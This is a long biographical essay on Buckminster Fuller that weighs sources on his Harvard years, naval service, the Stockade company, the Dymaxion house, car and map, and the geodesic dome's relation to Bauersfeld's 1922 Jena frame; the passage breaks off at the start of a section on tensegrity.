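# R. Buckminster Fuller: life, designs and ideas

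## Who was Buckminster Fuller, and what had he done by the age of 32?

Richard Buckminster Fuller (1895–1983) was an American designer, writer and lecturer. People remember him mainly for the phrase "Spaceship Earth" and for the geodesic dome, part of a sphere built from a network of triangles whose corners lie on the sphere's surface. Both came after 1927, the year he turned 32. By then he had left Harvard twice without a degree, served in the US Navy during the First World War, and spent five years running a company that made building blocks, until the company forced him out.

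### The archive and the storyteller

Fuller's early life is well documented but hard to establish. In the 1920s he began saving his letters, business papers and press clippings in a file he called the Chronofile. It grew to about 270 feet of paper, according to The New Republic, and is part of a larger archive that Stanford University acquired in 1999. The archive's guide in the Online Archive of California lists 1,300 linear feet of paper and 2,000 hours of audio and video, and The Brooklyn Rail's *Dare to Be Naïve* (2016) puts the whole archive's weight at forty-five tons. Fuller regarded his life as an experiment whose results should be on file, and he wanted researchers to use the archive.

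He also told his own life story for decades, in lectures, interviews and print. *Fuller's Own Basic Bio*, from The Estate of R. Buckminster Fuller, describes a 72-page curriculum vitae that he published from his own office late in life and kept revising until four months before he died. Friends and followers wrote most of the early books about him, and his archive stayed sealed until Stanford took it over. As late as 2009, Stanford University Press complained in its description of the essay collection *New Views on R. Buckminster Fuller* that there were several biographies but very little critical research.

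The fullest check on Fuller's stories is Alec Nevala-Lee's biography *Inventor of the Future* (2022), which compares them with the papers. Nevala-Lee found that Fuller was repeatedly wrong, or silent about something important, about his grades, his naval service, his failed businesses and the origins of his discoveries. He also found that Fuller had overstated his height by two inches. Nevala-Lee had admired Fuller since his teens, and the reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the falsehoods bothered him less than they should. If anything, that sympathy makes his corrections more credible, since he had no obvious wish to expose Fuller.

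Stanford's archivists independently found the same problem. Biographers had described Fuller as head of the mechanical engineering division at the Bureau of Economic Warfare, a government agency of the Second World War, but the archivists found no such division on the bureau's organisation chart.

Fuller started collecting his papers in the 1920s, after Harvard and the Navy, so a historian can follow his later career almost day by day but has less evidence about his youth. Fuller also chose what went into the Chronofile. A letter that contradicts one of his stories is strong evidence against it. Finding no support for a story is weaker evidence, and how much it counts depends on what paperwork the event should have produced.

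### Harvard, the mill and the meat-packers

Fuller entered Harvard in 1913, as four generations of his family had before him. He skipped classes, overspent and passed bad cheques. According to Invention & Technology's *Who Was Buckminster Fuller, Anyway?*, which gives the most detailed account of what followed, he cut his midyear examinations, went to New York with a year's allowance and bought a champagne dinner for the whole chorus of a Broadway musical. Harvard dismissed him, and his family sent him to a cotton mill in Sherbrooke, Quebec. He did well enough there for Harvard to take him back, but it then dismissed him again for "general irresponsibility".

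Accounts differ on how Fuller left Harvard. The guide to the Stanford papers says that Harvard suspended him after his freshman year and expelled him the year after. *Buckminster Fuller's Hall of Mirrors*, a review in The Nation, says he was expelled twice, as does the review in The New York Review of Books. The New Republic's reviewer writes that he dropped out because he could not manage his coursework or his money. All three reviewers were summarising the same biography, so "dropped out" is not evidence of a different record. It probably describes a student who stopped turning up and was then sent away by the college. The Stanford guide, written by people who had catalogued the papers, gives the most exact account.

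Fuller's own account of his motives at Harvard differs from the others. By 1983 the usual version, printed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Buckminster Fuller*, was that Harvard threw him out because he thought "playing around made more sense than the curriculum". One of the authorised biographies went further and said he engineered both dismissals because Harvard was so inert. Nothing in the other accounts suggests a plan. They describe an unhappy eighteen-year-old whose school friends had joined clubs that did not want him.

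The mill influenced his later work more than Harvard did. Fuller's job there was installing machinery, which is consistent with a Buckminster Fuller Institute chronology that lists him for 1914–15 as an apprentice machine fitter with a Boston firm that imported cotton-mill equipment. His family had hoped that manual work would teach him to value Harvard, but, in Nevala-Lee's words, he "identified with the machinists instead". After Harvard dismissed him a second time, a family friend found him a place with Armour & Company, the meat-packers, in New York. He carried sides of beef on a shift that started at three in the morning, then moved up to assistant cashier and assistant salesman. He stayed until the United States entered the war in 1917.

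### The Navy

Fuller's naval career began on the *Wego*, a wooden motor cruiser owned by his family, who spent their summers on an island in Penobscot Bay, Maine. According to The New York Review of Books, his mother offered the boat for naval service at his urging, and he became its chief boatswain, with his brother in the crew. NavSource's *Wego (SP 1196)* lists the boat as just over 34 feet long, with a top speed of ten knots, a crew of four and one machine gun. The Navy commissioned it on 9 August 1917 and returned it to its owner on 1 October 1918. In between, it patrolled the coast around Bar Harbor, looking for German submarines rumoured to be there. Fuller also commanded a second small vessel, the USS *Inca*, which later accounts describe as a crash rescue boat.

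In 1918 the Navy transferred him to Norfolk, Virginia, and from there he went to the Naval Academy at Annapolis for a short officers' course. The guide to the Stanford papers gives its length as a year, while The New York Review of Books, following Nevala-Lee, describes a special three-month programme. The shorter figure fits the dates better, because Fuller was still in Maine in the summer of 1917, reached Norfolk about a year later, and finished the course in time to serve as a communications officer on transport ships as the war ended. He enjoyed Annapolis, with its mix of theory and practical seamanship, and in later life he made naval training a model for how people should think.

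Fuller's most famous story from this period is about a rescue device. Navy seaplanes sometimes landed upside down in the water, and pilots drowned in their harnesses while sailors on nearby ships looked on. Fuller said he had devised a mast and boom that could reach out from a boat and lift the aircraft over in time, and that it had saved "hundreds of pilots' lives". Invention & Technology repeats this as fact and adds that the Navy adopted the device at once. Some reference works also describe his place at Annapolis as a reward for it.

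The Nation reports that Nevala-Lee could not find one credible source for the invention, or for Fuller's claim to have been present when President Wilson made the first transoceanic telephone call. A young officer might well have rigged a boom on a patrol boat without anyone writing it down, but a device that the Navy adopted and that saved hundreds of men should have left orders, drawings or pilots' accounts. Fuller may therefore have improvised a boom, but the story that the Navy adopted it and saved hundreds of men with it is very probably untrue.

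### Stockade

After the war Fuller went back to Armour as assistant export manager, then sold trucks for a few months. In 1922 he joined his father-in-law, the New York architect James Monroe Hewlett, in a building company. Hewlett thought ordinary masonry slow and wasteful, and had invented a light fibrous block that a factory could mass-produce. He named the method the Stockade Building System and made Fuller president and chief salesman.

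Writers disagree about what the block was and who invented it, but the patents resolve most of the disagreement. Fuller called the basic patent, US 1,604,097, the "Hewlett Patent" in his own patent on the manufacturing process, *Process of manufacturing fibrous blocks* (Google Patents), though Lives Retold, an online biography, credits the basic patent to him. Fuller patented a way of making the blocks, and he and Hewlett then jointly patented a way of building with them.

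The raw material was excelsior, shredded wood used to pack crockery, though straw would also do. Workers broke up the bales and chopped the fibre to an even length with an ensilage cutter, a farm machine that cuts fodder. They coated it with a liquid binder, either slaked lime or a mixture of magnesium oxide and magnesium chloride, which sets as a kind of cement. They drained off the surplus, separated the clumps with blown air, and blew the fibre into a perforated mould to harden. The patent requires a moulding force too small to compact the material, because the object was a light, rigid block full of connected air spaces. The Nation mistakenly describes the result as a brick of compressed wood fibre, perhaps because Hewlett and Fuller's joint patent calls the blocks "compressible", meaning that a building's weight would crush them.

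Because of that weakness, the wall in the joint patent, US 1,633,702 (*Building structure* on Google Patents), separates the part that carries the load from the part that fills the space. The builder laid courses of blocks measuring perhaps 16 by 8 by 4 inches, staggering the joints, with holes that lined up from one course to the next. At the top of each storey came a course of thicker blocks with a channel running along them. Concrete poured into the holes and the channel formed a row of slender columns joined by a horizontal beam, with steel rods tying the columns to the beam. The row of columns looked like a stockade, hence the name. The beam, about eight inches deep in the patent's example, had to be deeper than the columns were wide because it spread the weight of the floor among them. The next course of blocks was as thick as the floor beams were deep. A worker cut notches in it with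 an ordinary saw, and the ends of the floor beams sat in the notches, resting on the concrete. The blocks served as a mould for the concrete and then stayed in place as insulation, carrying no load.

The system was sensible, and the Buckminster Fuller Institute's chronology credits the company with 240 buildings under Fuller's presidency. But it repeats the entry word for word for 1927–32, when he no longer ran the firm, so the figure is better treated as a rough claim than an exact count. Fuller set up a factory with turntables and kilns and led the company's Midwest expansion from Chicago.

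The company was short of money throughout. A factory makes money by selling many identical products, but American houses in the 1920s were built as separate jobs, each with its own architect and subject to a local building code. The company had to persuade someone new for every sale. It needed cash to grow and brought in outside investors and managers, who quarrelled with Fuller and forced him out in 1927. According to the Stanford guide, Hewlett also lost his position and never recovered the money he had invested. Some interest in the block remained, and by the time the patent office granted Fuller's process patent in May 1931, the rights had passed to a corporation in Illinois.

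### The lakeside story

Fuller later described 1927 as the turning point of his life. As he told it, he was jobless and ashamed when he walked to the shore of Lake Michigan one night that autumn, intending to swim until he drowned. His first daughter, Alexandra, had died in 1922, and his second, Allegra, had just been born. Then it occurred to him that he had no right to kill himself: "You do not belong to you. You belong to the universe." He also said that on another evening, in a Chicago street, he found himself off the ground inside a sparkling sphere, and a voice told him that he thought the truth and should write down everything he thought. In one version, the voice called him "a first mini-Christ on earth". He said he then stopped speaking for two years, until he could be sure what he meant by each word.

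The story spread well beyond his lecture audiences. Even the guide to the Stanford papers says that the failure of the company and the loss of his daughter brought Fuller close to suicide, and that he then resolved to change the world.

Part of the story is certainly true. Fuller did lose the company, he was drinking heavily and living apart from his wife, and the family had no savings. The vow of silence is the easiest part to check, and the evidence contradicts it. Nevala-Lee writes that after the supposed revelation "Fuller never stopped talking". He ordered a booklet called *How to Work Wonders with Words* from a correspondence school. He also started a new venture for a factory-made dwelling, which became the Dymaxion house, and mailed a prospectus for it to two hundred people, including Henry Ford and Bertrand Russell.

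The night at the lake is harder to verify, because Fuller could have contemplated suicide without telling anyone. Barry Katz, a Stanford historian who wrote about Fuller, found signs of depression and anxiety in him around this time, so the misery was probably real. There is less evidence for the revelation. Nobody but Fuller could have heard the voice, and he told the story "many times in many ways", according to The New York Review of Books. Nevala-Lee calls it an "alleged visionary experience".

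One line in Fuller's diary may be the origin of the vision: "After much philosophical thought while walking about, worked out theory of spheres." It includes the walking and the spheres but not the voice or the lake.

Fuller said that the experience led him to treat his life as an experiment in what one person could do for all humanity. But he first set about starting another housing company, having already lost one. He named it Fuller Houses while it was still little more than a drawing board and a typewriter in a small Chicago flat.

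## Why did the Dymaxion house and car never reach mass production?

Fuller wanted his new company to mass-produce homes in a factory, as Detroit did cars. At Stockade he had tried to sell builders a better wall, but now he proposed to do without them. He also wanted to judge a house as engineers judged an aircraft, by its weight and how well it performed for that weight. Invention & Technology estimated that an ordinary family house weighed perhaps 150 tons, while Fuller thought three tons would be enough.

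### The 1929 house

Fuller planned to save weight by hanging the house from a mast. Steel cables from this central column held up a hexagonal house with a tent-like roof. A post must be fairly thick to avoid buckling under load, but a cable in tension cannot buckle and can be thin, so one post and many cables need much less material than heavy walls. The rooms radiated from the mast, which contained the heating, air conditioning and a self-vacuuming device. Fuller wanted the house to run on solar power and to be delivered by air. According to a Design Museum biography, he expected people to rent it, as they rented telephones from the telephone company.

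Fuller's target price for the Dymaxion house was $1,500, or 25 cents a pound, about what a 1929 Chevrolet cost by weight. The figure seems to be based more on that comparison than on an estimate of what the house would cost to build. Chevrolet could charge so little because it already had factories and customers, while Fuller had only a model. He was also counting on better materials. According to The Henry Ford's *What If We Reimagine How We Construct Houses—and Humanity?*, it took 16 years for the aircraft industry's aluminium and strong alloys to meet the needs of his design.

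The model, which the Chicago department store Marshall Field's exhibited in 1929 alongside a line of modern furniture, did give Fuller a brand name. The marketer Waldo Warren listened to him talk for two days, then combined syllables from words Fuller used to make "Dymaxion". Most accounts derive the name from "dynamic", "maximum" and "tension", though the Design Museum gives the last part as "ion". The Nation credits Fuller with coining it, but The New Republic and The Henry Ford agree with the Design Museum that an advertising man did. Fuller trademarked the name and used it for the rest of his career.

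### How the car worked

The Dymaxion car began as something closer to an aircraft. In the late 1920s Fuller sketched a "4D transport" with wings that inflated at speed, and in the 1960s he told the critic Hugh Kenner that the car had only been "the land-taxiing phase" of a flying machine whose jets nobody had yet invented. The flying machine was part of the plan from early on, and it influenced the car. Patton (2008), in the New York Times article *Dymaxion*, describes sketches that the sculptor Isamu Noguchi made for Fuller in 1932, in which the rear wheel lifts off the ground and a tail fin unfolds.

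Patton says the backer was Philip Pearson, a stockbroker who had left the market before the 1929 crash. Lane Motor Museum's *Dymaxion (replica)* names Anna Biddle, a socialite. Both may have paid. In March 1933 Fuller took over a workshop in Bridgeport, Connecticut, where he hired 27 mechanics and engineers, along with Starling Burgess, a designer of racing yachts and aircraft. The first car was running by July.

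It is uncertain how much of the car was Burgess's work. An excerpt from the website Synchronofile in Technoccult's *dymaxion car patent* (2009) describes how newspapers and books divided the credit. The New York Times first reported the car on 1 June 1933 as Burgess's creation, with Fuller "associated" in the project. By 22 July the same newspaper called Fuller the inventor and Burgess the designer, and the later book *Dymaxion World* called Burgess only "an assistant". The car's body supports the earlier reports, since it was built much like a racing boat, with aluminium tacked to an ash frame and a roof of taut painted canvas.

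*Motor vehicle*, the patent Fuller filed in October 1933, describes the car's mechanics. The body had a blunt round front and a long tapering tail, was widest about a third of the way back, and enclosed all three wheels so that air could flow past smoothly. The two front wheels, at the widest point, drove the car but did not steer it. A Ford V8 engine in the tail powered them through a shaft. The cabin extended well ahead of the front axle to counterbalance the engine, so the centre of gravity was no more than 40 per cent of the way back from the front axle to the rear one. The front wheels therefore carried at least 60 per cent of the weight, which gave them good grip.

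The car steered with its single rear wheel, which could turn almost 90 degrees to either side. A vehicle turns about a point on the line through its fixed wheels. If the front and rear axles are a distance *L* apart and the rear wheel is at an angle *θ* from straight ahead, that point is *L*/tan *θ* from the middle of the front axle. At 20 degrees, the distance is about 2.7*L*. As the angle approaches 90 degrees, the distance approaches zero, and the car spins around a point between its front wheels. Fuller delighted crowds by driving nose first into a parking space and swinging the tail in sideways.

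Driving in a straight line was harder. The steering did not return to the centre by itself after a bend, as an ordinary car's does, so the driver had to straighten it by hand about halfway round. Roads slope down from the middle to shed rain, and on that slope the rear wheel tended to slide downhill and pivot the car. The Truth About Cars' *Bucky Fuller's Dymaxion Car* (2015) adds that the wheel was in effect on a huge swinging arm, so the driver's corrections could set off an oscillation, which the motoring critic Dan Neil compared to the wobble of a bad caster on a shopping trolley. Crosswinds turned the car into the wind. The steering was also slow, with a gear ratio of about 30 to 1. Going from one extreme to the other took nearly fifteen turns of the steering wheel, and Fuller fitted a crank knob for spinning it.

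The car was harder to control at high speed. The design historian Russell Flinchum told Patton that the V-shaped underside tended to lift the tail, and that at about 90 mph the rear wheel apparently left the ground, as the flying version required. The driver then could not steer, because only the rear wheel steered the car. It is unclear whether any Dymaxion ever went that fast.

Fuller knew about some of this. In the patent he mentioned the danger of unsteady steering and specified a stiff frame to hold the rear wheel in line with the front ones. He also wrote that the front wheels could steer the car, but that he preferred to steer with the rear. For the third car he added a central tail fin, which improved its lateral stability, according to the Norman Foster Foundation's *Dymaxion Car*. In an unbuilt 1943 redesign for the industrialist Henry Kaiser, the front wheels steered at cruising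 speed, according to Washed Ashore's *Dymaxion car chronology*. With this change Fuller in effect conceded, ten years late, that rear steering was unsuitable for the open road.

### Claims and measurements

Most of the published figures for the Dymaxion car come from Fuller or his admirers. The Nation reports that, before he had built the first prototype, he told potential investors it had covered more than 100,000 miles. A 1934 newspaper caption, reproduced in Gizmodo's *Dymaxion "Car of the Future" (1934)*, gave the car's speed as 125 mph. The Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Dymaxion Car* gives a lower speed but still lists a capacity of eleven passengers. According to Patek Philippe Magazine's *Bucking the trend*, Fuller promised reporters that factory-built cars would start at $200, less than half the price of a new Ford.

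| | Claim | Independent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 120 mph (Invention & Technology); 90 mph (Buckminster Fuller Institute) | Probably 80 mph (Lane Motor Museum) |
| Fuel economy | 40 miles per gallon (Invention & Technology); 30 (Buckminster Fuller Institute) | A modern replica managed less than half of Fuller's figure |
| Passengers | 11 | Original blueprints show four seats, including the driver's |
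| Price | As little as $200 | $7,688 to build the second car (Lane Motor Museum) |

Nobody recorded the highest speed an original car reached, so 80 mph is a guess based on the engine. The passenger figures may not contradict each other, because the blueprints are for the first car and the second had a wider cabin. A handmade prototype always costs more than a production model, but this one cost 38 times the promised price.

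The best evidence on handling comes from the replica of the first car that Jeff Lane, the Nashville museum's director, spent eight years building. In Hagerty's *Looking Back at Tomorrow*, a writer who joined Lane on a 600-mile drive reported that Lane found 45 mph as fast as he could comfortably go. The writer had trouble keeping the car on course at 25. Neil, quoted in SolidSmack's *Buckminster Fuller's Three-Wheeled Dymaxion Car Hits the Road*, never exceeded 40 mph on a perfectly smooth road. Trained drivers in the 1930s probably did better than these people, who were new to the car. But the original may well have handled worse than the replica, because it used cables for its brakes and steering where the replica uses hydraulics.

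### The crash in Chicago

On 27 October 1933 the first car rolled over near the entrance to the Chicago World's Fair, killing the driver, Francis Turner, and seriously injuring his two passengers, the British aviator William Sempill and the French aviation official Charles Dollfuss. Lane Motor Museum gives the death toll as two, but *Crash at High Speed* (1933), a report in New Zealand's Evening Post datelined Chicago the same day, records one death and two injuries, and the later accounts agree with it. According to the report, the car was travelling fast, apparently hit a defect in the road surface and turned over twice. The report did not mention a second vehicle.

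Another car was involved in the Dymaxion crash, and Fuller, who had not been at the scene, blamed it entirely. He said that a Chicago parks commissioner had driven into the Dymaxion, and that somebody removed the commissioner's car before the reporters arrived. The History Blog repeats this as fact and adds that the inquest exonerated the Dymaxion two months later, when the crash was no longer news. But the other driver was a shoe salesman named Meyer Roth, and according to Nevala-Lee, eyewitnesses said his car hit the Dymaxion only after the Dymaxion had begun to roll.

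The coroner's inquest assigned no fault, but it did not clear the car's design. On the order of events, which matters most, the eyewitnesses' account carries more weight than Fuller's because he was not there. It also fits what later drivers found, since a bump at speed could start the rear of the car swinging. Turner may already have been swerving to avoid Roth, but a car that rolls over when its driver swerves has a design problem, and Fuller never admitted to one.

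Other accidents followed. In May 1935 Fuller overturned the second car with his wife and daughter aboard, though nobody was seriously hurt, and The New Republic mentions several more from Nevala-Lee's book. By then the money had run out. Patton writes that potential investors disappeared after the Chicago crash and that Fuller built the third car with an inheritance from his mother. By Fuller's own later account, Walter Chrysler had wanted to produce the car until bankers, worried about the value of unsold stock, threatened to call in their loans. The business closed in 1935.

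Fuller and Burgess repaired the first car, and Gulf Oil, which had bought it, kept using it for publicity. A fire in Washington later destroyed it, in 1939 according to Lane Motor Museum and in 1943 according to Washed Ashore. A London businessman had ordered the second car but no longer wanted it when it was ready. It may have served as a chicken coop for a time. It is the only one of the three cars that survives, and it is now in the National Automobile Museum in Reno, Nevada. The third went to Evangeline Stokowska, the wife of the conductor Leopold Stokowski, and was later used to promote war bonds in Brooklyn. A scrapyard probably cut it up in the 1950s.

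### The map

The Dymaxion map, which Fuller produced during the Second World War, was the one Dymaxion design that reached a mass public, because a magazine could print it. The map transfers the globe's surface to the flat faces of a solid, then unfolds it. Each face covers only a small part of the world, so flattening distorts it much less than the Mercator projection distorts the far north and south. Life published the map in 1943 on thick paper that readers could cut out and fold into a rough globe, although a panel of cartographers had advised the magazine to be wary of something that seemed "pasted together". The best-known version uses an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and The New Republic describes the Life map that way. The Design Museum biography gives the wartime map fourteen segments and dates the 20-faced version to 1954. This is probably right, since fourteen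 segments would match a solid made of eight triangles and six squares.

### The Wichita house

Fuller had meanwhile found manufacturers for parts of his house. In 1936 the copper company Phelps Dodge had him build a bathroom stamped from four pieces of sheet metal. In 1940 he worked with the Butler Company of Kansas City, which made steel grain silos, on an emergency shelter shaped like a silo. The British government needed its metal for weapons and never released any for the project, but the American forces ordered some of the shelters as temporary housing.

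The real opportunity to mass-produce the house came in 1944, when Beech Aircraft of Wichita, Kansas, would soon need a new product for peacetime and two federal agencies wanted to keep aircraft workers employed. Fuller redesigned the house as a circle 36 feet across, with about 1,000 square feet of floor, and workers at Beech stamped out more than 3,000 parts for it. The mast still carried the roof and the floor. A Plexiglas window ran around the outside, and a large ventilator on the roof turned with the wind. The house had two bedrooms and two bathrooms, and its parts packed into a single cylinder for shipping. It weighed 6,000 pounds according to The Henry Ford, the three tons Fuller had predicted in 1929, although the Design Museum gives four tonnes.

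A March 1946 press release, attached to the back of The Henry Ford's photograph *Assembly Line at Beech Aircraft Plant, Wichita, Kansas, 1946*, promised 200 houses a day from early 1947. Over 300 working days that makes 60,000 a year, the same number a Beech promotion gave for its own plant, according to King Air Magazine's *Beechcraft*. Larger totals included other factories, with 250,000 houses a year from all of Wichita's idle aircraft plants and a million from those in the whole country. All these figures described capacity, and nobody had contracted to build any of the houses.

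Accounts of the house give two prices. Beech's promotion offered a complete house for $6,500, "the price of a Cadillac", and Crawford (2026), in *After WWII, flying saucer-shaped houses almost filled American suburbs*, gives the same figure. The lower price, $3,700, comes from Invention & Technology, which ties it to an eventual output of half a million houses and cites no source. Most likely, $6,500 was the advertised price and $3,700 was a price hoped for much later. The house met, or nearly met, its weight target, but it cost more than four times the 1929 figure of $1,500.

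Sources disagree about the number of orders. The Henry Ford and Crawford both give about 30,000 unsolicited orders, the Design Museum says "thousands", and Invention & Technology says hundreds arrived "complete with checks". All of these could be true if only a few hundred people sent money and the rest sent letters. Marc Greuther, chief curator at The Henry Ford, told Crawford that nobody knows how many were serious and how many were "swept up in the moment". There is also reason to doubt that all 30,000 were firm orders. At $6,500 each, they would have been worth $195 million, and a company with that much business should have been able to raise the $10 million or more it needed to equip a factory.

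Beech Aircraft never received a contract to mass-produce the Dymaxion house. The Design Museum biography blames Fuller, saying that he insisted on perfecting the design before production started, so the banks lost patience and withdrew. The Henry Ford more neutrally cites disagreements between Fuller and his investors, and Invention & Technology cites "internal political struggles". These accounts are compatible, and none of them mentions a technical failure.

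William Graham, a Wichita businessman, bought the parts and in 1948 put up a house near Andover, Kansas. He made it part of a larger family home and disabled the ventilator, so no family ever lived in the house as Fuller had designed it. It stood empty after Graham's death until his family gave it to the Henry Ford Museum in Michigan in 1991. Conservators restored it, and visitors can now walk through and feel the suspended floor sway slightly.

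### Why the two projects failed

The car's rear steering was a serious design fault, and more money would not have fixed it unless somebody had also moved the steering to the front. Lane Motor Museum thinks that better funding and more engineering talent could probably have produced a viable car for the 1930s, though one too complex for mass production. That seems fair, but the result would not have been much like Fuller's car. The fault was also partly responsible for the shortage of money, since the crash frightened off the investors. Fuller chose rear steering even though his own patent allowed for the alternative, and he let a sponsor take the first prototype on public roads within months of finishing it.

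No comparable fault is known in the house, but the evidence is thin, because a prototype and one altered home cannot show how thousands of roofs and ventilators would have lasted. The immediate problem was finding the cash for $10 million of tooling. Spread over a year's output of 60,000 houses, that was less than $170 each, a small part of the price. But the company had to spend the money before it sold any houses, and lenders needed to know when sales would begin. The company could not tell them because Fuller was holding out for a better design.

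Fuller had more freedom with the car than with the Wichita house, where other people had a say. His contract with Pearson let him spend the money even on ice cream, and he ran the project as he pleased until the money ran out. He may have compromised so little with the Wichita investors because he had lost Stockade to earlier ones, but a factory that large needed their money. His next idea for housing, the geodesic dome, could start much smaller.

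## What did Fuller contribute to the geodesic dome?

A dozen students could put a geodesic dome together from light parts in a summer, so unlike the Wichita house, it did not need a factory. Fuller was not the first to build one. The German engineer Walther Bauersfeld had put a very similar frame on a factory roof in Jena in 1922 and covered it with concrete. Fuller replaced the concrete with a thin skin, gave the dome its name, patented it in the United States and persuaded the military and large companies to use it.

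Fuller took the name from geometry. On a sphere, a geodesic is the shortest path over the surface between two points. It is an arc of a great circle, a circle like the equator that has the same centre as the sphere. The struts of Fuller's domes roughly follow such arcs.

### How the dome works

The design starts with an icosahedron, the solid Fuller also used for the Dymaxion map. It has 20 equal triangular faces, 30 edges and 12 corners. The corners all lie on one sphere, so the solid is roughly round, but a large building in that shape would need very long struts. The designer therefore divides each edge into *f* equal parts (Fuller called *f* the frequency) and joins the division points with lines across each face, splitting it into *f*² small triangles. The new corners lie on the flat faces, slightly inside the sphere, so the designer moves each one straight out from the centre until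 it reaches the sphere.

A full sphere of frequency *f* has 20*f*² triangles. Each triangle has three sides and shares each side with a neighbour, so there are 30*f*² struts. Euler's formula (corners minus edges plus faces equals two) then gives 10*f*² + 2 corners. At any frequency, five struts meet at each of the 12 original corners and six at every other corner.

The pushing stretches some struts more than others. A strut's length is 2*r*·sin(*θ*/2), where *r* is the sphere's radius and *θ* is the angle between the lines from the centre to the strut's two ends.

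In a dome with *f* = 2 and a radius of 5 metres, each edge of the icosahedron spans 63.43 degrees at the centre. Each half spans 31.72 degrees and needs a strut of 10 × sin 15.86°, or 2.73 metres. The struts that join the midpoints of the edges span 36 degrees and measure 10 × sin 18°, or 3.09 metres. The full sphere has 42 corners and 120 struts, 60 of each length. With one of the original 12 corners at the top, ten of the long struts form a ring around the equator. A hemisphere includes that ring and half of the remaining struts of each length, so it needs 30 struts of 2.73 metres and 35 of 3.09 metres.

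Higher frequencies need more lengths. In his dome patent, *Building Construction* (1954), Fuller gave 5 different lengths for a frequency of 4, 16 for a frequency of 8 and 56 for a frequency of 16.

Triangles keep the frame stiff because the lengths of a triangle's three bars fix its angles, whereas a hinged square can lean over into a diamond. The strut lengths also fix the shape of the whole sphere. Each corner's position takes three numbers to describe, which makes 30*f*² + 6 numbers in all. Six of them describe only where the sphere is and which way it faces, leaving 30*f*², exactly the number of struts. Each strut fixes one distance, and in a convex shell of triangles that is enough to hold every corner in place, so the dome needs no columns.

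A sphere also encloses more space than any other shape with the same surface area. A smooth hemisphere with a radius of 5 metres holds 262 cubic metres under 157 square metres of shell. A box of the same volume needs at least about 195 square metres of wall and roof, nearly a quarter more.

### Two summers at Black Mountain

In 1948 Black Mountain College, a small experimental college in North Carolina, lost its architecture professor a week before the summer session and hired Fuller as a substitute. He arrived two weeks late, towing a trailer full of models made of cardboard, wire and glass marbles. Kenneth Snelson, a student who had come to study painting, helped him unpack. In 2008 Snelson described Fuller's two summers there to Connie Bostic in *Kenneth Snelson interview*. By then he had been at odds with Fuller over credit for decades, but other accounts agree with his on the main facts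 about the domes.

Fuller had brought rolls of the aluminium strip used for Venetian blinds. The students marked out a circle about 50 feet across, punched holes where the strips were to cross and pinned them together. The strip was floppy, so Fuller planned to stiffen it by taping three lengths together into a hollow beam. The students lifted the net with poles, but it would not stand. McCray (2016), in *Buckminster Fuller's Geometric Futures*, writes that it collapsed, though in Snelson's account it never rose. It became known as the Supine Dome. Fuller meanwhile found a photograph of a fruit fly's chromosomes in a book and called everyone over to admire what he saw as the identical pattern, and nobody told him that it looked nothing like the dome.

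He came back in 1949 with a new design, made of aluminium tubes with cable running through them, and about a dozen students from the Institute of Design in Chicago, where he had been teaching. This dome stood, and photographs show Fuller and the students hanging from it. McCray credits the college's art students with building it, but Snelson, who was there, credits the Chicago group, which did not get on with the others.

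Neither dome used the even grid described above. According to Snelson, they followed 31 great circles that Fuller had taken from various geometrical solids. The college's mathematician kept saying that all of Fuller's geometry was already known. Fuller had worked out the even grid by 12 December 1951, when he applied for his patent. The patent office granted the patent on 29 June 1954 as US 2,682,235. The dome was the first of his inventions to make him much money. Time's 1964 profile, *The Dymaxion American*, put his gross income over the previous ten years at about $1 million.

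### The dome in Jena

Bauersfeld, chief engineer of the optical company Zeiss, needed a dome to test a planetarium projector in, and it had to be light enough for a factory roof. German inflation had made cloth expensive but left steel fairly cheap, so he chose a net of steel bars. Peña Fernández-Serrano and Calvo López (2019), in *Projecting Stars, Triangles and Concrete*, traced his calculations through the Zeiss archive. Bauersfeld started from an icosahedron and found that dividing each edge into *K* parts gives 20*K*² triangles, 12 corners where five bars meet and 10(*K*² − 1) where six meet. These totals are the same as for Fuller's dome, with *K* in place of *f*.

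| | Bauersfeld's frame, 1922 | Main example in Fuller's patent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting solid | Icosahedron | Icosahedron |
| Frequency | 16 | 16 |
| Diameter | 16 m | Up to about 15 m |
| Different bar lengths | 50 | 56 |
| Covering | About 3 inches of concrete | Plastic skin |

Fuller and Bauersfeld divided up the sphere differently, so Peña Fernández-Serrano and Calvo López go a little too far in concluding that Fuller patented the same dome that Bauersfeld had built. According to *The optimization process leading to the tessellation of the first geodesic dome* (2022), Bauersfeld aimed for triangles of equal area in his final grid, a method that apparently no dome designer has considered since. In his patent, Fuller suggested drawing the icosahedron on a paperboard hemisphere, dividing its curved edges equally, joining the points with great-circle arcs and measuring the struts with a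 draughtsman's dividers. Bauersfeld's grid needed fewer different bar lengths, so it was, if anything, better suited to manufacture.

The legal claims in Fuller's patent are much broader than his drawings. The first claim covers any roughly spherical building frame whose main parts follow approximate great-circle arcs and form a three-way grid of nearly equilateral triangles. It does not mention the icosahedron, the materials or the skin, and the frame in Jena seems to fit it. Zeiss had never patented the grid itself. Its two patents of November 1922 cover a way of making concrete domes and the joint between the bars. Fuller's patent cites only two earlier works, an American patent from 1930 and a magazine article from 1938. There is no sign that the examiner knew about the frame in Jena, so the grant is poor evidence that Fuller was first.

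The main difference was the covering. Bauersfeld used his frame to support sprayed concrete, which buried it. The frame and projection surface weighed about 9 kilograms per square metre, while three inches of concrete weigh about 180. Fuller left the frame bare and stretched plastic over or under it. He wrote that his frame and skin weighed 0.78 pounds per square foot of floor, against 50 for many conventional walls and roofs. This comparison overstates the dome's advantage, since a plastic skin does not do everything a wall does. But his example, 49 feet across, weighed 1,140 pounds in total, and its struts packed into a bundle 5 feet long, whereas the concrete dome in Jena could not be packed up.

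Writers disagree about whether Fuller knew of Bauersfeld's work. Weingardt (2006), in *The Father of Synergetics*, says he did not, and The New York Review of Books agrees. The Art Institute of Chicago's *Temcor Geodesic Dome* says the dome at Jena inspired him. He could have seen pictures of such a dome. Becoming Bucky's *Supporting Documents*, a blog post, points to a photograph of the bare frame in the September 1929 issue of Popular Mechanics, a magazine he read. The artist László Moholy-Nagy, who started the Chicago school where Fuller taught, had also published a picture of a Zeiss dome under construction. This doesn't prove that Fuller saw or remembered either picture. He probably developed his dome independently, since he would hardly have begun with Venetian blinds and 31 great circles if he had been copying Bauersfeld.

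### Snelson and tensegrity

The evidence against Fuller is stronger for tensegrity. In a tensegrity structure, the rigid struts do not touch, and a continuous network of cables holds them in place. Fuller made up the word from "tensional integrity", and many people assume he invented the structure too.

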